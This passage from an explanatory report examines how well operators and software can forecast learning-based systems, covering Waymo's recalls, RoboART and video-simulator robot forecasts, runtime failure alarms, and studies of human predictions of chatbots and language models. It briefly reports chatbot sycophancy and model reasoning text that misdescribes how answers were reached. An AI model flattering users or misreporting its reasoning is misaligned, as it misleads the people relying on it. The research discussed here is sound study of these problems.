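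The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also excludes freeways. A fleet that stays off the road in storms has an advantage over people who drive through them, unless the benchmark adjusts for weather. These uncertainties don't come close to reversing the result. The same can't be said for fatal crashes, because proving a rate for them takes many more miles.

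An operator can use the record to forecast the average number of injury crashes per million miles on roads like those the cars already serve, but can predict very little about a particular trip. At Waymo's overall rate, a five-mile ride carries a risk of an injury crash of about 3 in a million. Predicting "no injury" every time would almost always be right, but would not identify the dangerous rides. One of the cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is studying the crash. From the seven pedestrian injury crashes in the record, a forecaster could have expected about one every 39 million miles, but could not have predicted the street or the day of this one.

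### School buses, floods and a power cut

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. School buses are common in cities, so any sensible list of operating conditions would include them.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event by monitoring its cars in service. Its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the defect to software released from 20 August until the release of 5 November. An update therefore introduced the defect. Test results describe only the version tested, and a crash rate pooled over years of driving averages many versions.

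The regulator opened an investigation in October, after an incident in Georgia. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after the update. According to The Robot Report, the district's letter to the regulator listed 19 incidents in that school year. In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

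NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another car that passed a bus in Austin, on 12 January 2026 in clear, dry daylight. The car was the first vehicle to stop, then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had flagged a doubtful case and referred it to a person, much as Directive 3000.09 would have a weapon do. Forecasts of such a system therefore also have to cover what its remote staff will do.

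Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. The company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) and pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision. For the same reason, none of them appear in the crash record. A car could pass a loading bus every morning for a year without changing the injury rate, as long as no child was hurt.

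A different kind of failure occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car slowed but drove in, and the water swept it away, though nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on faster roads "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The fallback could therefore fail even when the car had detected the flooding.

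Waymo responded by restricting the conditions in which its vehicles drive. According to NHTSA's recall letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all 3,791 affected vehicles had these changes by the day of the accident. Three weeks later, a permanent remedy was still in development. The crash record would not have helped anyone predict this accident either, because it counts miles from only five places and San Antonio is not one of them.

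NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes a June recall of 3,871 vehicles. Construction zones are as foreseeable as school buses, but a list of conditions with just the entry "freeways" would have covered them without requiring anyone to test them.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a problem with Waymo's driverless cars that testing one car at a time could hardly have found. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions that day, but that so many had requested confirmation at once that replies were delayed and waiting cars added to the congestion. A list of test conditions might well have included a traffic light without power but not a power cut affecting every light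 in the district, with the whole fleet requesting help at once.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Defenders of the method can argue that finding failures and correcting them across the fleet is how it is supposed to work. Monitoring found the first school-bus event, and the flood limits reached every vehicle within a day, whereas a human driver who learns not to enter floodwater doesn't automatically pass that lesson on to other drivers. The accounts of the flood and school-bus incidents mention no injuries, and the average injury rate over the same months stayed far below the human benchmark. Aviation became safe partly in the same way, by investigating each failure and correcting every aircraft of the type involved.

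Critics reply that the gaps were found in use on public roads, partly because a school district had cameras on its buses. The first repair was not enough, either. *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a commentary by the safety researcher Koopman, concludes that the December recall failed to fully address the problem. An operator who relied on the company's word in late November would have predicted that the cars would stop for buses, and would have been wrong within days.

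Both sides are right about the events, but the events alone don't show whether the method is converging. Suppose cars meet a condition they mishandle once per million miles. There might be ten kinds of such conditions, each occurring once per 10 million miles, or a thousand kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. In either case, engineers will see about ten failures over the first 10 million miles. If they then fix every kind they have seen, they will have removed about 1% of the danger if there are a thousand kinds, but more than 60% if there are ten, because they will have found about six of them. An outside observer would see about the same number of failures and the same speed of repair in both cases.

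Among ten failures, several would repeat an earlier kind if only ten kinds existed, but almost none would if there were a thousand. A company that published its surprises by kind, including the harmless ones, would let outsiders estimate how many kinds remain undiscovered. Buses, floods, roadworks and a power cut within a year are four surprises with no repeats. That is too few for a reliable estimate, but the lack of repeats is not reassuring.

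How much the undiscovered conditions matter depends on what the operator is forecasting. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of runs within its declared conditions and ends in disaster on 1 run in 100,000, and that 1 run in 10,000 meets an unlisted condition without anyone noticing. If all of those runs failed, the overall success rate would fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If they all ended in disaster, the disaster rate would be eleven times the tested figure. An operator with an incomplete list can therefore forecast average performance well while being very wrong about the worst outcomes, which are the ICRC's main concern.

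Waymo is also an unusually favourable case because it both develops and operates its cars. It chooses the streets, sees every car's logs and can change the limits overnight. A hospital that buys a delivery robot, or an army unit that receives a new drone, has a list of conditions that someone else wrote, perhaps for an earlier version of the software. Its staff must decide for themselves whether the list covers a wet ramp or a burning village. Mistakes are also harder to learn from in war, because there may be nobody left at the site to report that a strike hit the wrong truck, and the enemy has no reason to reveal which decoys worked.

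## The case for letting software make the forecast

A hospital porter deciding whether a delivery robot can manage a wet ramp can check a list of permitted conditions, look at the ramp and perhaps recall earlier runs. Some robotics researchers think software could do better by estimating the robot's chance of success. The porter would read the estimate and decide whether to send the robot.

Their case rests on how learned systems fail. Whether the robot copes with the ramp depends on what its network learned in training, which nobody can see by looking at the ramp. Software can measure how the network responds to a picture of the ramp. It can also check hundreds of conditions for far less than it costs to stage them with a real robot, and repeat the checks after every update. Rechecking would have been useful to Waymo, whose school-bus defect came from a software update.

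In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up objects, using more than 3,000 demonstrations in which the objects lay in many different places on a table. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. People could easily misjudge this, expecting the arm to cope with the new height and to have more trouble with the person.

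### Editing the robot's photographs

The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, built RoboART to forecast such drops without running the robot in the new conditions. The arm's controller, or policy, is a neural network that turns camera images into movements. RoboART starts with camera images from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image generator changes one thing in each image, following a written instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It produces four versions, and another model picks the best or rejects them all. The team used 100 edited images for each condition.

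RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. Before choosing a movement, the policy converts the image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Two scenes that the policy treats alike have similar lists. For lists a and b,

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. An image's score is its average distance from the five or ten most similar images in the training data.

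RoboART then turns the scores into a forecast. If the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary runs, RoboART sets an alarm threshold so that about 35% of images from ordinary runs kept out of training score above it. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images that do not exceed this threshold. If 90 out of 100 images edited to show a higher table exceed it, the forecast is 10%.

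The threshold only makes the two totals match, which doesn't show that the ordinary images above it come from the runs that fail. In more than 500 trials with a real arm, the team tested the hypothesis that the totals would still match in new conditions. They tried two policies of different design in twelve conditions: three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person nearby and the changed table height. The gap between predicted and actual success rates averaged 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. RoboART also ranked the conditions by difficulty fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

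Each actual rate came from only about 20 trials, so even a perfect forecaster could have been off by up to about 0.09 on average by chance. The first policy's 0.10 is close to the best result the test could have given. The paper describes 0.19 as roughly within the noise too, but averaged over twelve conditions, it is about twice what chance would produce. An error of 0.19 could lead an operator to expect a robot to succeed two times in three when it succeeds less than half the time.

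The forecasts were still good enough to guide further training. The team collected about an hour of extra training data in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst. Retraining raised its success rates there two- to sevenfold.

### Rehearsing the run in generated video

RoboART uses only the start of a run, so it cannot represent a cup slipping halfway through, whereas a learned video simulator, often called a world model, can. The policy chooses a movement, the simulator generates the camera images that would follow, and the policy responds to those images. At the end, a person or another AI model judges whether the robot in the video succeeded.

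In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used this method to forecast performance in new conditions. They edited the opening image, ran the policy in simulation, then built the same scene with real objects and ran the robot. For their strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would lower its success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates across these changes was 0.86, although the predicted rates were too low.

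The videos also show how a policy fails, which a probability alone does not. In one simulated scene, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but headed for a banana, a more familiar object. In another, it closed a laptop that still had scissors inside, and the real robot did the same when the team set up the scene with props. An operator who has to explain a forecast, as the ICRC would require of a weapon's user, could learn more from such a video than from RoboART's percentage.

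The closest match between video and reality comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Six policies had each attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots, and the researchers generated a video of each of the 540 attempts. GPT-5 judged which videos showed success. The six predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

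This is less useful to an operator than it looks, because the simulator received the session's sequence of actions as well as the opening image. Nobody has that sequence before a real run, since the policy chooses each action after seeing the result of earlier ones. The rates can also match when individual forecasts are wrong. If the videos showed success in ten sessions that failed and failure in ten that succeeded, the predicted rate would still be exactly right.

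Correlation has a further weakness, which is that it ignores the level of the forecasts. If four policies really succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs, and a simulator predicts 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the average error is 25 points. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) makes the general point that a simulator can order policies correctly while being badly wrong about each of them. Developers who want to know which version of a policy to keep may need only the order. In tests reported in *PrimeSim* (2026), one simulator had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. (The comparison there was with a conventional physics simulation, not with real robots.)

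Most importantly, a correlation across policies doesn't show how well a simulator predicts performance in a condition that none of the sessions included. Suppose six policies succeed 30% to 80% of the time in ordinary conditions, and all fall to 10% when the table is higher. A simulator that hadn't learned the effect of table height might still predict 30% to 80%. Its published correlation would be just as high, because it was measured only at the ordinary height. To test forecasts for new conditions, researchers have to hold the policy fixed and change the conditions, as Choromanski and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues did.

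There is some reason to expect errors in precisely those cases. Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so simulators tend to generate successes. In *MiraBench* (2026), one simulator showed a completed task even after researchers had altered the robot's actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing simulators turned failed grasps into completed tasks, mostly in settings where the true success rate was low, and *GroundedDream* (2026) found that simulators overestimated the weakest policies most. Simulators could make the same error when a new condition causes a good policy to perform badly.

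Better training reduces the problem. The model in *DreamTrue* cut the average error, measured against a physics simulation, from 12.92 to 7.08 points, and Tu and colleagues trained theirs on deliberately spoiled actions so that it would learn what failure looks like. But an operator can't correct for optimism by subtracting a few points from every forecast, because the Google DeepMind simulator was too pessimistic. Forecasts of how a robot will fail are also much less accurate than forecasts of how often it will. Across seven simulators in *WorldFailBench* (2026), the predicted frequencies of failure at different stages of a task were wrong by 16 to 34 points on average.

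### Alarms during the run

Both methods require someone to name the condition first. RoboART can forecast the effect of a higher table only after someone has thought to ask about table height. An alarm that monitors the robot during a run could respond to a condition nobody listed, but by then the run has started and the operator can only interrupt it.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two warning signs. The first is a series of unfamiliar images. To detect them, the team trains a network to reproduce the output of another network, which has fixed random weights, on images from successful runs. The two outputs match on similar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. The second sign is a wide scatter, without clusters, in the policy's planned movements. The policy generates many possible next movements for the same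 image, and the software measures their spread. Plans that cluster around passing a cup on the left or on the right are fine, but a shapeless spread suggests trouble. The software raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over the last few moments, exceed their thresholds.

The thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that RoboART also uses. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and rank the 50 scores from lowest to highest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions: below all the others, between two neighboring scores, or above them all. If the engineers set the threshold at the 46th score, five of those positions are above it, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or just under 10%, however complicated the network is.

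The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate engineers can promise. With ten runs, the highest threshold they can set is the largest of the ten scores. A new successful run exceeds that threshold with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so they could not promise a false-alarm rate of 5%. Römer and colleagues had 50 successful runs for their simulated tasks but only 10 for those on real robots.

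This guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never sounded would satisfy it. Guaranteeing a limit on missed failures would require examples of failure, which are dangerous to collect and never complete. The guarantee also applies only when the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, which is not the case after a distribution shift. In fog, for example, even a run that is going well may produce high scores throughout, so its score is no longer equally likely to land in each position. The false-alarm rate could then be far above 10%.

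The team tested the alarm on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They introduced changes, such as blocks of a different size, and compared three ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, covered by the guarantee | 59% | 13% | 45% |
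| Varying over the run, covered | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Varying over the run, not covered | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The threshold not covered by the guarantee had the best overall score because it caught more failures and did so earlier. False alarm rates exceeded the team's limits of 1% to 10%, even for the two covered thresholds, but the tests included altered conditions to which the guarantee does not apply. The team also chose the threshold type and scoring window length that worked best on these same tasks, so the alarm may do worse on a new task.

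The delivery robot fails in 14 of every 100 runs in the first season. An alarm with the error rates in the last row would catch about 13 of those failures, but it would also interrupt 30 runs that would have succeeded, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. With the error rates in the middle row, it would catch 10 failures and interrupt 14 good runs. Which is better depends on how much harm a failure would do. A hospital might accept 30 needless stops to prevent a collision with a patient, but probably not to prevent a late lunch delivery.

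### Models that forecast other models

The reasoning that some language models write before they answer is another source of forecasts. A person who reads it to judge how firm the answer is may be misled, because the text often doesn't accurately describe how the model reached that answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) train a second model to find whatever signals the text contains, including any that a person would miss.

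The researchers built a Behavior Forecaster from a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, with a new output layer that produces a number instead of text. To make training data, they gave the original model each question ten times and counted how often each answer came back. The forecaster then learned to estimate, from the record of one run, the chance that another run would give the same answer. A second forecaster learned to estimate how much the answer depended on each part of the question. To train it, they removed one part at a time and ran the model ten more times after each removal. Making the training data takes a lot of computation, but the researchers have to do it only once. After that, each forecast takes a single pass over the text.

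On one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predicted rates of repeated answers had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the true rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, much larger general models that have since been superseded, scored 0.224 and 0.267 from the same text. On the second task, the forecaster scored 0.653 and the larger models scored 0.417 and 0.522. The forecaster used less than one ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power.

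Forecasts were less accurate on new kinds of questions. The researchers used three sets of questions, covering mathematics, fact-checking and logic. When they trained a forecaster on two sets and tested it on the third, the correlations for repeated answers were only 0.242 for fact-checking, 0.118 for mathematics and 0.005 for logic. Some further training on the new set raised them to 0.539, 0.193 and 0.438, but an operator who needs a forecast on the first day does not have examples from the new domain to train on. Forecasts of which parts of the question mattered transferred better, with correlations of 0.368 to 0.650 before any further training.

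A model can repeat the same mistake ten times out of ten, so even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show whether the answer is right. An assessor model predicts success instead. To build one, researchers take a log of past jobs, describe each job by what it demanded of the system, and train a second model to predict from those demands whether the system succeeded. For the imaginary driverless cars in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the demands would be how thick the fog is and how winding the road is. An assessor does much the same as operator B, but it can handle many more conditions at once.

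An assessor needs no access to the system's internals and no trial run, so a hospital could build one for a robot it bought, using its own records. The assessor also makes its forecast before the job starts, when the operator can still cancel. But it can use only what the log contains, so it would have the same trouble as operator B with unrecorded gravel or unusually thick fog.

### What people do with the forecast

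A good forecast helps only if the operator uses it well. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people to guide a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. Participants could steer or let the robot drive itself. In some tasks, the robot first simulated the trip 100 times and displayed its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants instead saw ratings chosen at random.

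Teams with genuine ratings failed significantly less often than teams with none. Part of the improvement may have come from people giving up, because abandoned tasks became more common and did not count as failures. Participants steered more when the rating was low and less when it was high, as the designers intended, but they tended to do so whether or not the rating was accurate. A forecaster that is wrong in a new condition could therefore mislead an operator who would otherwise have been careful.

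*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises similar work in which supervisors who saw a simulated delivery robot's confidence reports completed more deliveries than those who did not. These studies measured decisions and results, so they don't show whether people's own forecasts became more accurate.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, come closer to measuring that. They analysed responses from 101 people who predicted how a robot arm would do on 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from a stove to a sink, and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. Before predicting, participants saw different combinations of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts from real trials of a similar task. Only the estimated success rate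 significantly improved predictions, and participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time.

That is a poor result in absolute terms. The arms' real success rates, which the paper lists, average about 66%. Someone who always predicted success could have expected to be right that often, and someone who always chose the likelier outcome would have been right about 76% of the time. The participants had the information to do this, because the "estimates" were the real rates. However, the researchers inferred predictions from whether people agreed that they were confident of success, rather than asking for them directly. They counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure, which probably made cautious people look like worse forecasters than they were.

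A real robot's estimates would be less accurate than these, particularly in new conditions. The study therefore tested how people read a good forecast, not whether a robot can produce one. It suggests that a display should show more than a percentage. The display could also show the operator which outcome is more likely and what the decision would be at that level of risk.

### When the forecaster and the robot fail together

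Most of these forecasters are neural networks trained on their own data, so they may be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as the robot. An operator who trusted both would then have no warning.

Supporters have a good answer to part of this. The forecaster's job is easier than the robot's, because it only has to recognize that the scene looks unlike the training data, not work out how to pick up a cup from a higher table. It can therefore still be right in conditions where the robot fails. Without any trials at the new table height, RoboART correctly forecast that the change in height would reduce the robot's performance far more than the person nearby would.

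This answer can fail in the coin game, because RoboART's measure shows whether the network treats a scene as familiar but not whether it should. A program that has learned to go right doesn't need to track the coin, so its internal representation of a level with the coin moved could be almost the same as that of a familiar level. The measured difference would then be small, leading to a forecast of success. The difference was also small with the person beside the table, but that forecast was correct because the arm could safely ignore the person.

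A video simulator might catch the coin failure. The video would show the program running to the right and leaving the coin behind, unless the simulator had been trained on so many successes that it drew the coin being collected anyway. Using forecasters that work in different ways therefore gives some protection, as long as they do not miss the same failures. Majumdar and colleagues point out that RoboART cannot detect a change that leaves no trace in the images, such as a heavier object that looks the same. A video simulator that starts from the same image would also have no information about the extra weight. A force sensor in the gripper might reveal it, but only once the robot had started to lift.

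Testing a forecaster in many new conditions shows how often it fails in them, and the number of conditions matters more than the number of trials. RoboART's 500 trials covered twelve conditions. If a thirteenth were chosen in the same way, the rank argument behind conformal prediction would give a 1 in 13 chance that its forecast error would be larger than any in the first twelve. An operator whose robot is about to drive into smoke cannot assume those odds, because the smoke was not chosen as the twelve conditions were, from a list of lighting colours and table backgrounds.

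## How accurately people forecast learning-based systems

An operator without forecasting software has to predict what a system will do from a mental model, which is an understanding of what the system responds to. It does not have to match the system's internal workings, just as people can set a refrigerator's controls correctly without knowing how it moves heat. The mental model only has to give correct predictions in cases the operator has not seen, and researchers can test this by asking people for predictions and counting how many are right.

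*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,250 people in the United States could predict 25 algorithms that rank political posts in a social media feed. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of its rule. Participants then practised on pairs of posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each guess whether they were right. Finally, they made the same kind of guess about new pairs, without feedback.

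Guessing at random would be right half the time. Participants were right 85% of the time on average for five of the algorithms and 54% for the other twenty. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the twenty.

### Why commas were harder than a language model

The researchers had chosen the algorithms to vary on three conditions, and only those five met all three. An algorithm is "available" if its concept comes readily to mind in that setting. Likes are available to anyone looking at a feed, but the share of punctuation marks that are commas is not, because hardly anyone thinks about commas when reading political posts.

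A concept is "compact" if a person can hold it as a single idea. Writing quality is compact, but one algorithm put well-written posts first if they had many likes and badly written posts first if they had few, which is hard to see as one idea. An algorithm is "aligned" if it applies the concept as the person would. A ranking by likes is not aligned if the programmer adds random noise to the counts, and a ranking by humour is not aligned for readers who find different things funny.

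An algorithm's complexity did not determine how well people predicted it. Two of the five predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate how well written or how factual a post was, and another used a deep-learning system that detects toxic language. Nobody could trace those calculations, but people could judge the same qualities in their own way and reach much the same ranking. Participants were right at most about 60% of the time on algorithms that counted commas or first-person pronouns, which takes only a few lines of code.

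People mostly went wrong because they failed to find the rule. Participants who described it exactly made correct predictions 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the rule fully or nearly so, and 125 of them had one of the five predictable algorithms. Many of the others relied on whatever was prominent on the screen. When likes, views and reposts did not affect the ranking, 44% of participants still thought they did.

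The results could have contradicted the theory, even though the alignment condition requires an algorithm to apply a concept as people do, which makes it predictable to people who know the concept. Participants still had to find the concept after a short look at a feed, and they could have failed. The researchers also found that meeting two of the conditions brought no detectable benefit over meeting none, which does not follow from the definition of alignment.

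A well-informed operator could do better than 54%. Anyone who knew that an algorithm ranked by commas could presumably predict it almost perfectly, so a sentence in the manual would fix that problem, though no manual could help with random noise. With a trained network, the developer may not know the rule either, as in the coin game.

### Good scores from wrong theories

Some participants predicted well with the wrong rule. One woman, whose algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views, always put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns went by the dates of the posts and scored almost perfectly. These shortcuts worked because length and date happened to correlate with the real rules in this collection of posts, and they might have failed without warning in another.

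The task was also easier than most decisions operators make. Each pair contained one post the algorithm had ranked very high and one it had ranked very low, whereas an operator's difficult cases are often close ones, such as a mist that might or might not count as fog. All the posts were political, which made other differences between them easier to notice. Unlike real algorithms, the ones in the task never changed.

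The participants were online workers who earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth of thirty. They had no training as operators, the task had no physical setting, and mistakes could not hurt anyone. They chose between two posts and gave no probabilities, so the experiment did not measure calibration. Popowski and colleagues also selected clear cases, some of them contrived, and used few rankings that real platforms use. Their experiment shows what can make an algorithm predictable, but not how many of the systems people actually operate are like the five and how many are like the twenty.

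### Predicting one's own chatbot

People who configure a system themselves are closer to an operator's position. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before talking to it, participants predicted on scales from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show eight traits, including empathy, honesty, humor and formality.

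The researchers compared these predictions with measurements from inside the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they had the model write responses that showed the trait and responses that showed its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with the trait. They then scored the chatbot by how far the activations pointed in that direction after the model read the participant's instructions.

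Each of the eight scales had two ends, such as empathetic and unempathetic, and the researchers could analyse fifteen of the sixteen. Participants' predictions correlated with the measurements on all fifteen. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, so participants had a fair idea of whose instructions would produce the more empathetic chatbot. But their average prediction was significantly too high or too low on eleven of the fifteen. They expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and truthfulness than the researchers measured, and less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

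Karny and colleagues call this a pronounced optimism bias, in which people overestimate good traits and underestimate bad ones. The evidence that people underestimate bad traits is thin. Sycophancy was the only bad trait they significantly underestimated, and they slightly overestimated how antisocial their chatbots would be. People made their largest error on a neutral trait, when they greatly underestimated how serious the chatbots would be.

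The size of the bias is also doubtful, because nobody scored what the chatbots said. The study relied on an internal measure that was good for empathy, only moderate for sycophancy, and weak for the tendency to make things up. The measure also used different units from the predictions. For example, the study compared a participant's 8 out of 10 for empathy with a fraction of the highest activation that the researchers could produce with extreme instructions. People who give generous ratings would look optimistic on this comparison even if they knew exactly how the chatbot would behave, though the correlations don't have this problem.

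About half the participants saw a circular chart of the measured traits before they started chatting. They rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and afterwards they trusted their chatbots somewhat more than the other group (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). But they revised their instructions about as often, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The researchers did not ask for new predictions after showing the chart, so the experiment did not measure whether it made anyone more accurate. Operators may be worse off if a chart like this increases their trust in a system without improving their forecasts.

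### What one answer tells people about the next

People rarely see a system do everything they plan to use it for, so they predict how it will handle new tasks from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations across 79 tasks. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

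The researchers point out that this habit can lead people to get worse results from a more capable model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the stronger model see it solve advanced problems, trust it with all of mathematics and get more wrong answers.

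To look for this effect, the team trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's revisions, and compared its estimates of human belief with the answers of eight models. Their score rises with belief in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones, and always saying 50% gives 0.50. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who acts only when 99% sure, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

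The scores are only weak evidence that the models differ. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, a score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right. The other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392, so people were overconfident about all eight to nearly the same degree. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, and gaps that small could be due to chance.

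GPT-4's lead under equal weights may not reflect better forecasting either. Someone who gave every answer a 62% chance of being right, without distinguishing good answers from bad, would score 0.57 on a model that was right 80% of the time and 0.46 on one that was right 35% of the time. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.57.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system that can do hard things can be trusted with easy ones, a natural rule for deciding what to delegate. They gave 32 language models released from 2020 to 2023 questions from five areas, including addition, anagrams and geography. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people they expected to fail it.

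The models got more questions wrong as difficulty rose, so human expectations of difficulty had some predictive value. With few exceptions, though, the models made errors at every difficulty level. Every model in Meta's LLaMA family answered fewer than 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, so users still had to check its answers at every level. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so these error rates are weak evidence about today's systems.

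The mismatch between human and machine difficulty has appeared in newer work, though. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compares how hard the same questions were for medical students and for AI models, using more than 3,200 questions in each of two exams. The rank correlations were 0.32 and 0.33. A doctor who expected a model to fail on the questions that students find hard would do better than chance but miss many of its errors.

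### Feeling able to predict

Operators often have to say whether they understand a system well enough to use it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how predictable a system seems to people. They rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. The paper then compares these ratings with people's actual predictions.

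The 200 participants in that comparison studied a program that judged restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It handled negation badly, so it judged "Wasn't good" to be positive. After seeing 20 examples, half of which the program had got wrong, participants predicted its verdicts on new sentences. They felt fairly confident, with an average rating of 5.39. How predictable they found the program had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many verdicts they predicted correctly.

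People's sense of how well they could predict the program could also change separately from their accuracy. Participants who saw the important words highlighted in colour felt better able to predict the program than those who saw the same information as a bar chart, but their predictions were no more accurate. Adding random noise to the word scores made predictions worse without changing how well people felt they could predict.

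People's sense of how predictable a program is can be partly accurate. When Schuff and colleagues controlled for trust and several other factors, people who found the program more predictable predicted it slightly better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse. In a separate study with an invented program that sorted shapes, people's ratings responded when the researchers varied how predictable it was. The researchers suspect that familiarity explains the difference. Anyone can tell whether a restaurant review is favourable, and participants may have mistaken that knowledge for knowledge of the program, whereas nobody has prior opinions about how to sort made-up shapes. By the same reasoning, a hospital porter who finds a ramp easy to walk up may feel sure that the delivery robot will manage it.

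### Explanations and practice

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help people predict its behavior. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation and 63.4% with one. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 out of 5 without an explanation to 4.38 with one.

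Accuracy depended much more on how the question had changed. When the new version only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time without explanations. When it overturned an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one example, the original question is whether the king of France visited Berlin, and the new one is whether the president would visit if France had a president and no king.

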